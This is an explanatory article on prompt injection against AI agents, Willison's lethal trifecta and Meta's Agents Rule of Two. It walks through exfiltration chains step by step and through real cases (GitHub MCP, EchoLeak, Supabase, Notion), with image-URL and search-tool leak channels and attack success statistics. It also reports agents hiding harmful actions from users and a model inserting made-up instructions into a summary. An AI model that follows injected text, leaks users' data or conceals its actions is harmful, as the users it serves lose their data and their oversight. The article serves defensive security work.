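# The Lethal Trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two: Limiting What an AI Agent Can Combine

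## Why an AI agent may obey text it was only meant to read

The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two are rules of thumb for people who build or use AI agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. Both concern how much power one agent should have at once. Simon Willison (2025) named the first in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. If an agent can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out, a stranger can use it to steal the data. In October 2025 Meta widened the idea into the Agents Rule of Two, which also counts lasting changes an agent makes to other systems, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three risky properties at once.

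Both rules assume that a language model will sometimes follow instructions in a document that its user only wanted it to read, and neither depends on the model becoming more careful. This happens because of how agents work.

### The loop an agent runs

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a function that the agent can call. An assistant that summarises email, for example, might have one tool that lists messages, another that opens a message and a third that sends a reply. When a user asks it to summarise the morning's messages, the program around the model, called the harness, adds the request to the context window, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next step. The window already holds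 the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and descriptions of the tools.

The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it writes a request to list the new messages. The harness reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then writes a request for the first message, and the harness adds the full text of that message. These steps repeat until the model writes the summary and stops.

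Earlier steps stay in the context window, so a message that the assistant opened at its third step can still affect what it does at its thirtieth. A session is one run of the agent on one context window, and it ends when a fresh window starts. Long tasks may outgrow the window, and many agents then use compaction, in which the model summarises everything so far and continues from the summary. A stranger's text may survive compaction, since the model that read the text also writes the summary. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, recounts that OpenAI caught a model in training adding instructions it had made up to such a summary, though OpenAI saw this extremely rarely and noticed no change in the model's behaviour in that run.

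Anyone who knows the user's address can put text into the assistant's context window by sending an email. Suppose one of the morning's messages contains a request for the assistant to find certain other messages and forward them to the sender. The user never asked for that, but the assistant has the tools to do it, and the request is now in the context window alongside the user's own. A very similar case involving Superhuman AI, an email product, came to light in January 2026. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail. Text in one message then led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to a form that the attacker controlled. Superhuman issued a fix.

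### Instructions and data in one stream

A person reading that message would see that it came from outside, but the model has much less evidence of its source. Everything the harness adds to the context window joins a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and the model's only operation is to predict the next token. In December 2025, David C of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models therefore enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

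Prompt injection occurs when an AI agent processes content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. It is named after SQL injection, an older flaw in websites that built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who typed commands in SQL, the database's language, could make the database run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) explains that he coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 because developers of AI applications also combine trusted instructions with untrusted text. David C agrees that the flaws are similar but thinks the resemblance is dangerous, because it leads experienced web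 developers to expect the same fix. A language model has no separate slot for data, and he sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as programmers mitigated SQL injection.

An AI agent can obey text it was only meant to read even when no attacker planted it. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, Willison (2025) describes a demonstration chatbot that a developer built in 2024. The chatbot looked up relevant passages in the documentation for one of Willison's software projects and pasted them beside the user's question. The project's release notes happened to contain a sample prompt that told a model to play a gerbil. When asked for the meaning of life, the chatbot answered in the character of a witty gerbil.

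Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's words and a tool's output begin and end. Model makers train their models to rank these roles, so that a model should treat text from a tool as information and never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because the wording was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The team then ran the probes on text whose style suggested one role while its marker indicated another. The probes identified the role suggested by the style, so the model internally represented text that sounded like the user in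 much the same way as text marked as the user's.

The same measurements predict which attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most. This correlation might have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also changed the style of a set of injected texts while keeping the argument the same, and the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Those texts were a kind of attack the team had devised for the study, so the second result applies less directly to ordinary injections in web pages and email.

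A model that resists an injected command might recognize that the command came from a tool's output, in which case rewording it would not help the attacker. Or the model might match the command to attacks from its training, which leaves it vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly rely on such matching, since determined human attackers keep breaking models that score almost perfectly on standard tests.

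### Why this is not jailbreaking

Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model. The attack works because the application joins trusted text to untrusted text, and he does not use the term when nothing joins the two. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past the safety filters built into a model. Many people use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any trick that gets a chatbot to misbehave.

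In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the most common harm is an embarrassing screenshot. In a prompt injection against an agent, the user is usually the victim, and the harm depends on what the application can do. Making a translation program talk like a pirate does no real harm, but injecting a prompt into an email assistant puts the user's whole mailbox at risk.

The distinction also explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests gives so little protection against prompt injection. A request to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing objectionable, and the assistant should comply if it comes from the user. An injected request can use the same words, and the model has trouble identifying who wrote them. Willison therefore warns developers against buying injection detectors trained on jailbreaks. He grants that the techniques overlap, since some jailbreaking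 methods also defeat defences against injection, especially those that rely on a model to spot the attack.

### Tools from many makers

When one company designs an email assistant, someone there can consider all its tools together. Often nobody can do this when the tools are connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. An MCP server is a package of tools, and despite the name it is usually a program that users install on their own computers. It offers its tools to a client, the application that contains the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security blog, points out that the client can discover a server's tools at run time. The client's maker therefore cannot know beforehand what the finished agent will be able to do.

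Suppose a user adds a server that fetches web pages to an email assistant whose mailbox server only reads mail. On its own, the first server exposes no secrets because it only fetches public pages, and the mailbox server can't send the mail anywhere. Connected to the same model, the two make an agent that can read a private message and then request a web address with part of the message written into it. Whoever runs the website at that address will find the text in its logs. The newspaper Mint makes the general point that each server may be secure individually while the combination is not.

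According to Willison, software companies have promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this type that researchers reported in their products, usually by closing the route by which the data left. No company can do that for a combination that users have assembled themselves. MCP in effect leaves a security decision to end users, and Willison thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to make it.

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, notes that the danger exists wherever a model with tools may read untrusted text, so the protocol (MCP) did not create it. But MCP does add a place to put such text: the description of each tool. The model reads these descriptions, users normally do not see them in full, and a server can change them after the user has approved the tool. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that instructions in one server's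 tool description could make an agent leak a user's WhatsApp history through a second, legitimate server. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and Willison would treat this recommendation as a requirement.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it has authority that the attacker lacks and misuses that authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix classical confused deputies, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the confusion.

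### Making an injection unlikely, or making a harm impossible

Some defences lower the chance that an injection succeeds. A developer can add warnings to the system prompt, mark outside text more clearly as data or run a detector over incoming content, and a model maker can train the model to ignore commands in tool output. These measures help. Willison, a critic of such measures, wrote in June 2026 that the training appeared to have made attacks much harder to carry out. But the defences are still probabilistic. The same injection may fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth, as Mint notes, and an attacker can phrase it in endless ways.

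Security people are hard to impress with a high success rate because an attacker can keep trying. Willison calls 99 percent "a failing grade" in application security. Suppose that a filter stops 99 percent of injections and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 emails then gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. With 500 emails, the probability exceeds 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a model might reject one wording every time. But the attacker can change the wording after each failure, so assuming independence may well understate the risk.

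Some observers take a different view, Mint reports. They think software engineers should stop expecting certainty and work with tolerances and safety margins, as bridge builders do. That seems right for accidents, since an agent that deletes the wrong file one time in ten thousand may be tolerable. It is less convincing for attacks, because an attacker, unlike the load on a bridge, searches for the weakest point.

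Other defences don't change the model but limit the harm a successful injection can do. If the email assistant has no sending tool and displays its summaries as plain text, with no images or links, a hostile message can still take over the model completely. The summary may then be false or omit something the user needed to know, but the assistant cannot forward the mail. Engineers call such a safeguard deterministic because ordinary code enforces it, regardless of how the model interprets what it reads. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, takes the same approach by restricting outbound network requests. OpenAI states that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and affect its answers.

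David C suggests that designers judge the stakes by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista for the principle that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. A user wouldn't let a random correspondent search their mailbox and send from it, so an assistant reading that correspondent's email should not have those tools either.

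A deterministic rule can still have holes. Superhuman restricted where its product could load images from, but data leaked anyway because the rule allowed a Google domain whose forms store whatever a web request carries. An engineer can find such a hole by examining the rule, and can close it for every wording of the attack at once. Nobody can yet examine a model and establish that no wording will make it follow an attacker's instructions. The same problem applies to a second model that reviews the agent's actions before they run, however good it is, because its verdict is also a prediction from text, some of which the attacker may have written.

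The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two are both deterministic defences. They are based on the assumption that an injection will get through, and they limit what the agent can do when it does. The limit holds only while something other than the model enforces it.

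## The lethal trifecta and how a leak runs through it

Willison wrote his post of 16 June 2025 mainly for people who use AI agents and choose the tools for them. In April he had described the mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and ways of sending data out as a "toxic combination", and in a 26 May note about a leak through GitHub's official MCP server, he called it the lethal trifecta. In the June post he defined the three properties and concluded that people who connect tools themselves can stay safe only by never giving one agent all three. He also warned them not to expect the companies behind the models to protect them.

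The three properties in the lethal trifecta are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way an attacker could use to steal the data. Each covers more than a user is likely to think of at first.

### What counts as each property

The post sets no threshold for how sensitive private data must be. Mailboxes and company files count, and in his talk that August Willison also included the transcript of the current conversation, since the user may have typed something private into it. The notes that some chatbots keep about past conversations count too. In July 2026 a researcher showed that Claude could leak a user's name, employer and home city from such notes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists healthcare, finance, education and law among the fields whose tools often expose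 models to sensitive data. Some data matters mostly because it gives access to something else. For example, a thief who gets a password-reset email may be able to take over the account. Almost any useful agent has access to private data to some degree, and that degree determines how much harm a leak would do.

Willison defines exposure to untrusted content as any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model. Content is untrusted if an attacker could have written it, wherever it is now stored. For example, many companies have software that turns each incoming support email into a ticket in an internal system. The ticket looks like the company's own record, but a stranger wrote it. Users can also bring in the attacker's text themselves, for instance by asking for a summary of a PDF that contains white text on a white background. A mailbox has two of the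 trifecta's properties, because it holds the user's private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can add to it.

Outbound channels are the easiest of the three to overlook, because an agent with no tool for sending messages may still have several. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can send private text to an attacker's site by including it in the address it requests. The same tool also brings in untrusted content, since the attacker controls what the page contains.

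An image can leak data the same way, even if the agent has no fetching tool. Suppose the agent's answer includes an image whose address contains part of a private message. The user's app requests the image to display the answer, and the request delivers the text. A link can do this too, but the user has to click it. Even a search query can leak data if the search tool accepts web addresses, as a researcher found with the workplace app Notion in September 2025.

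The agent can also write the data somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a public code repository or a reply on the attacker's own support ticket. Data can leak if an outsider can see any result of what the agent does, which is harder to judge than whether the agent can send email. Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email only to the user's own inbox. But Willison noted in May 2026 that those emails could contain external images, so data could leak when the user opened one.

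### One leak, step by step

Take an email assistant that can search a mailbox, open messages and send them. A theft could go as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant. The attacker has no access to the mailbox and needs only its address.
2. The next morning, the user asks for a summary of new mail. The assistant opens the attacker's email, and the harness adds the text to the context window.
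3. The model treats the instructions as part of its task and writes a search for password-reset messages. The harness runs the search with the user's permissions and adds the results to the context window.
4. The model writes a request to send those messages to the attacker's address, and the harness sends them.
5. The model goes back to the summary and leaves out the attacker's email. The user reads an ordinary account of the morning's mail.

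Untrusted content enters at the second step, private data at the third, and the outbound channel opens at the fourth. The search tool returns the data it was called to find and the sending tool delivers it, so an engineer who tested each tool would find no fault. The only error occurs when the model treats a stranger's text as if its user had written it.

The theft is complete before the fifth step, but concealing it gives the attacker more time, and attackers can get current models to help hide it. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a competition in which an attack counted only if the agent performed a harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in scenarios that included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success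 rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Taking one property away

If the assistant never opens anything a stranger could have written, for example because it works only on the user's own drafts, the attack stops at the second step. The attacker can still send the email, but its text never reaches the model. The assistant could still put private data in the wrong place by mistake, without anyone planting an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loads passwords while fixing a program, after which they end up in an outgoing email.

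Suppose instead that the assistant reads strangers' mail but has no access to the rest of the mailbox. It might be a program that sees one new message at a time, in a fresh session, and forwards each to the right department. The injection succeeds and the model tries to search for password resets, but it has no search tool, so the chain breaks at the third step. The attacker might still get the assistant to send spam or a fraudulent request from the company's address, which could do considerable damage without revealing a secret.

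Without the outbound channel, the chain stops at the fourth step, where the model has the private messages but can't pass them on. Willison considers this property generally the easiest to remove because the agent loses the least usefulness. A user who wants summaries can do without automatic sending, but an email assistant that can't read email is pointless. However, this defense depends on finding every outbound channel. That may be a reason to prefer the stricter advice in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, which doesn't include an outbound channel in its test for high risk. The survey recommends treating any system that mixes instructions, private data and untrusted content as high risk unless it has strong controls.

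If an injection works, the three properties together are enough for an attacker to steal data. Each is also necessary, so removing any one stops this attack. An agent with all three may still run for years without leaking data, because nobody attacks it or because the model ignores the injected instructions. Willison's post makes the stronger claim that an attacker can "easily trick" such an agent. That was fair in June 2025, but it is less true of the most resistant models of 2026.

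The order of events also matters, because the agent must be able to send something after it has read both the attacker's text and the private data. An assistant that sends all its mail first, and loses the sending tool before it reads anything, could have all three properties during the day and never leak through this chain. Willison's test doesn't depend on order, which makes it easy to apply but stricter than necessary.

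Removing one of the three properties stops data theft, which is all Willison claims it does. In August 2025 he pointed out that if an agent can delete files or spend money, exposing it to malicious instructions may be enough to cause trouble, even when there is no private data to steal. Meta later included such actions in its Agents Rule of Two.

Analysts and researchers often use the phrase for other trios, according to TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, an article for heads of corporate security. Its alternatives include an agent's power to reconfigure other systems, its ability to improve itself, its speed, its unpredictable running costs and its persuasiveness. These may all be real risks, but they are separate, so capping an agent's running costs does nothing about its persuasiveness. Willison's three properties are stages of one attack, and the phrase is useful mainly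 because removing one property makes the others much less dangerous. He had hoped to avoid this sort of drift. People had wrongly guessed the meaning of "prompt injection", so he chose a name whose meaning nobody could guess, expecting them to look it up.

### Tools that are harmless one at a time

Connecting tools can complete the trifecta even when each tool has only one of the properties. A user might connect three tools to the same model over a few weeks. The first searches the tax documents on the user's computer. The second shows customer reviews from one online shop, and the third sends calendar invitations to any address.

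Used alone, the tax tool gives the agent private data but doesn't expose it to strangers' text or let it send anything. The review tool exposes the model to text written by strangers, but a hostile review can at most spoil some shopping advice. The calendar tool can send invitations to anyone, but when it is the only tool, only the user tells it what to send. Any two of the tools are also safe from this kind of theft. With the tax and review tools, a hostile review could make the model open a tax return, but the return would appear only on the user's own screen. With the review and calendar tools, the review could make the model send a stranger an unwanted invitation, but the invitation would contain nothing private. With all three connected, a review can make the model open the tax return and copy the figures into the description of an invitation to the attacker.

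The user could have connected these tools in any order, and whichever came last would have completed the trifecta. Approving each tool once, on its own merits, therefore does little to rule out a leak, because a tool that was safe when approved may become part of one after the user adds another. Some packages provide all three properties at once. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read both issues filed by strangers and private repositories, and could publish proposed changes.

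### Why 99 percent is a failing grade

Willison's remark about failing grades goes back to a webinar in May 2023. Some developers wanted a second AI model to screen the first model's inputs or outputs. In *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, Willison (2023) granted that such a filter might catch 99 percent of previously unseen attacks, but said that if a defence against SQL injection worked only 99 percent of the time, nobody's data would be safe.

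The 63 percent chance that 100 emails give an attacker against such a filter comes from a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p at 1 percent, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Willison's June 2025 post mentions filters that vendors claim catch 95 percent of attacks, which would lower the number of attempts to 14. A filter that caught 99.9 percent would raise it to 693. Each time the share of attacks a filter misses falls by a factor of ten, the attacker has to send about ten times as many emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

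Measurements now show how far real attempts depart from this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack got through 4.7 percent of the time in a test by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier (2026) quotes similar figures from Anthropic for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column of the table applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

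| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, and by a wide margin in the last two. This is probably because it uses an average success rate, when the rate varies widely between targets. Suppose half of all tasks are immune to a certain attacker, and each attempt on the other half has a 2 percent chance of success. The average is still 1 percent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 43 percent of tasks, because more attempts don't help against the immune half.

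This is better news for the owner of a single mailbox than for a company, because an attacker who wants any employee's mail can move on from the mailboxes where the attack fails. The employees probably all use the same model too, so wording that works on one mailbox may well work on many, and the losses would then happen at the same time.

The value of p depends heavily on who measures it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own average success rates for instructions hidden in content that agents process: 3.77 percent for Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. Luna looks safest by these averages, but it is the weakest of the three in the figures that Schneier quotes, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9 percent of the time against Luna, 30.4 percent against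 Terra and 20.0 percent against Sol. The tests used different attacks, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's averages would rank the models in the opposite order. Often a buyer can't make the comparison. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* found that Anthropic published results for repeated attempts on Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

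Models have clearly improved. Injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in only 2.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts, a lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's for one attempt. Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection remains impossible in general, even though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The attempts were only what those particular people thought of, so they don't limit p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, as tightly as a random sample of everything an attacker might try. Such a sample would put p below about 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence.

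### The Economist's case for safety margins

In September 2025 *The Economist* published two articles about the trifecta within a week. Willison, whom the magazine had interviewed for the first, called it the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. He liked the second, *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, much less. In the passages he quotes, it recommends the example of engineers in Victorian England. They could not trust their iron, which was often below standard through incompetence or fraud, so they built everything stronger than necessary, and many of their works have lasted well over a century. Programmers, the article argues, learn to think of a security flaw as an error that disappears once someone fixes it, so they keep trying to fix language models with more training data and cleverer system prompts.

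Willison mostly accepts the comparison, but not for security, where an adversary will find any remaining way to succeed. He repeats that the only reliable protection against this class of attack is to remove one of the three properties.

Willison's argument is stronger where redundancy means adding more filters. Two filters that each miss 1 percent of attacks would together miss only one in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. Failures in spare girders are close to unrelated, since a flaw in one does not create a flaw in the next. But the failures of two filters trained on similar examples are probably related, and an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it passes both.

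Engineers can also build a safety margin into an agent's limits. They can remove two of the three properties where removing one would be enough, so that a forgotten channel exposes nothing private, and they can reduce what a thief would gain. In November 2025, Willison advised that any passwords or keys a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

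## Leaks shown in real products, and how common the combination is

Security researchers have found the lethal trifecta in several widely used products. Four of their demonstrations from 2025 show where its three properties come from.

| Product | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server (May) | The user's private code repositories | Bug reports that anyone can file on a public repository | A proposed change to the public repository, which anyone can read |
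| Microsoft 365 Copilot (June) | Mail, files and chats that the employee can open | An email from any sender | An image in Copilot's answer, which the browser fetches |
| Supabase's MCP server (July) | The database behind an app | Support tickets written by customers | A new message in the attacker's own ticket |
| Notion 3.0 (September) | A team's shared workspace | A PDF from outside the team | A search tool that accepts web addresses |

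Each product supplied all three properties by itself, so the leaks didn't depend on users mixing tools from different makers. Users had to connect GitHub's and Supabase's servers to a client such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, but they didn't need a second server. Users of Copilot and Notion didn't have to connect anything. In each case, one company had put the combination together and could have noticed it before release.

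### Strangers' text next to private data

GitHub is a site where programmers keep their code in repositories, and one account can own both public and private ones. Anyone may file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. The team wrote instructions for an agent in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues. It was running Claude 4 Opus and was connected to GitHub's MCP server. The model followed the instructions in the issue, read the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to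 move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped this attack. But Invariant Labs notes that many users set the client to always allow a tool and then stop watching. The injection was fairly simple, yet it worked on Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time and had been heavily trained for safety.

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets a coding agent query them. The security company General Analysis described a developer who keeps customers' support tickets in the same database as access tokens for other services. The developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, tells the agent to read the table of tokens and add its contents to that ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker can read the tokens by opening the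 ticket. Such tokens may be more valuable than the rest of the database because they give access to other systems. Willison (2025) singled out this case because General Analysis had found the whole trifecta in a single MCP server.

Supabase and the researchers seemed to disagree about whether the attack bypassed row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each account may see. General Analysis wrote that the agent's account bypassed the rules. Supabase denies in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its MCP server bypasses them. Both can be right, because the database enforces the rules on every account they cover, but the agent used an administrative account that they don't cover. Supabase accepts that the server had higher privileges in this case.

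Neither attacker had to break into anything. In customer support, code hosting and shared documents, outsiders routinely add text to systems that also hold private records, so connecting an agent to just one of these systems may be enough to cause a leak.

### Leaks without a sending tool

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's data, and only employees can use it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at Aim Labs, a security company's research group, still got data out by emailing an employee.

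When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds these to the context window. These passages can include text from a stranger's email. To make this likely, the team wrote one long email with sections on many common workplace topics, such as holidays and training new staff, and repeated the instructions in each. The employee had to ask Copilot about something close enough to one of those topics, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why researchers call the attack "zero-click".

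The instructions led the model to put the most sensitive item in its context window into an image's address, so displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send that item. The trifecta can therefore apply to a chatbot that only looks things up, even if people wouldn't call it an agent.

Several defences should have stopped this:

- Microsoft ran a classifier that looked for injections, but the email read like ordinary instructions to a colleague and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
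- A filter removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.
- Copilot normally names the sources of its answer, but the email gave it a reason to leave this one out.

Ravia's team could obtain anything in Copilot's context window, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved to answer the employee's question. The window holds less than the employee's whole mailbox, and the attacker couldn't choose the question. But when an employee asks about a merger, the window is likely to contain documents about it.

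Notion is an app where teams keep documents and databases. Version 3.0 added agents that can work through several steps on their own, and within a day of its release Abi Raghuram of CodeIntegrity had published a demonstration of a data leak. The Decoder reports that the researchers hid instructions in a PDF disguised as a customer feedback report. When a user asked the agent, which was running Claude Sonnet 4, to summarise the file, it read a list of the team's clients, put their names and yearly revenue into a web address and passed the address to its search tool.

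Unlike EchoLeak, this attack requires somebody to give the agent the file. But Willison notes that any Notion user who summarises the wrong PDF can expose the whole team's private data. Notion could also connect its agent to GitHub, Gmail and Jira, a project tracker, and each connection might add another way for data to leak.

Schneier (2025), in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, quotes Willison's three properties and remarks that they are "basically the point of AI agents". This fits Notion, whose users want an agent that knows the team's documents, reads the files they receive and looks things up on the web. Few of them would probably miss the search tool's ability to accept complete web addresses, but that was all the attack needed to send the data out.

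Supabase and CodeIntegrity both used Willison's phrase but changed its meaning in their reports. Supabase named his three properties, then restated them "in technical terms" as a language model, the ability to call tools on its own and access to sensitive data. According to The Decoder, CodeIntegrity's three were AI agents, access to tools and long-term memory. Neither list mentions untrusted content or an outbound channel, so a developer using either list to check a product would have no reason to look at the support ticket or the search tool.

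### What the makers changed

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone by patching its server, because the code had no bug. It suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the leak it demonstrated. A session on the public repository would contain no private code to leak, and a session on a private repository would normally contain no issues from strangers. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules, so the suggestion also advertised its product, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that product.

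In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would scan whatever an agent was about to write to a public repository for credentials, such as passwords and keys, and block the call if it found any. Credentials follow recognisable patterns, but a salary or a plan to emigrate does not, so this check would probably have let through everything that Invariant Labs obtained.

In December, GitHub (2025) introduced two measures against the injection itself. By default, the server now removes text that a person wouldn't see on the page, such as invisible characters and hidden parts of code blocks, but it doesn't remove instructions written in plain view. The other measure, Lockdown mode, hides issues, comments and pull requests in public repositories if they were written by people who don't have permission to change the code. It doesn't affect private repositories.

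Lockdown mode would have kept the attacker's issue out of the context window. It would also have hidden every other stranger's bug report, even though the user in the demonstration had asked to see the open issues. This may be why GitHub left the mode optional. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) later reported a flaw in the mode. When several people shared a server, some versions checked authors' permissions with the credentials of whoever had connected first, which could misclassify content as safe or unsafe.

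Microsoft had more control, because it ran all of Copilot. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw appears in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. To Ravia's knowledge, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack before the patch.

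In July 2025, Supabase promised on the programmers' forum Hacker News to add finer permissions, clearer warnings to users and more guardrails, such as a model to detect injections. It also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's procedure for reporting flaws or answered its messages. By September, Supabase had concluded that guardrails were not enough. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model to ignore any commands inside them, and had checked that even weaker models resisted the attack, but this lowered the risk without removing it.

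Supabase now tells developers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live database with real customers in it), and to use a test database or anonymised records instead. The advice is sound, but many people won't follow it because, by Supabase's own account, its users include people who build apps by describing them to an AI, often alone, and who have no separate test database.

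The company also offers a read-only mode, which would have blocked the attack General Analysis described, since that attack required the agent to write to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection its main concern in that mode. An agent that can only read the database might have another tool that sends email.

As a quick fix, Willison suggested that Notion stop its search tool from accepting web addresses, and The Decoder reports that Notion issued a security update. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a leak through another outbound channel, summarised in hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026). A hostile résumé led Notion's AI to add an image to a page used for tracking job applicants, with the page's text in the image's address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address, but it had already saved the edit, and the browser requested the image before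 the user could answer, so the text leaked even if the user clicked "no".

Some makers don't treat every such report as a flaw to fix at once. According to Willison, when a researcher showed in November 2025 that Google's coding tool Antigravity could leak data through images, Google classed the report as intended behaviour. Google's page on the tool did list data theft through prompt injection among the known issues it was working on, so Google would not pay rewards for reports of it.

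### How many MCP servers have a piece of the trifecta

Demonstrations can't show how common the combination is, because researchers choose products in which they expect to find it. For *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead examined 1,360 MCP servers, with 12,230 tools between them, from two public directories and a list on GitHub. They included only servers that a single command can install and start.

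The team sorted tools into three roles that closely match the trifecta. An external ingestion tool fetches text that an attacker might have written. A privacy access tool reads sensitive files or personal data, and a network access tool can send any text to an outside destination.

First, a language model read the description of every tool and proposed roles, and three people checked its proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that might be risky. The team then had Cursor run these tools, where possible with planted test data, to see whether they did what their descriptions suggested. A model read the logs, and three people again checked its conclusions. 1,062 tools passed this second check, or 8.7 percent of all the tools.

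| Role | Tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | 487 (4.0%) | 128 (9.4%) |
| Privacy access | 406 (3.3%) | 155 (11.4%) |
| Network access | 190 (1.6%) | 96 (7.1%) |
| Any of the three | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three | 2 (0.02%) | 2 (0.15%) |

The 27.2 percent figure is the share of servers with at least one piece of the trifecta, and nearly all of these have only one. Only two of the 1,360 servers had all three. By this count, GitHub's and Supabase's servers are unusual, and most people who end up with the trifecta through MCP will have combined several servers.

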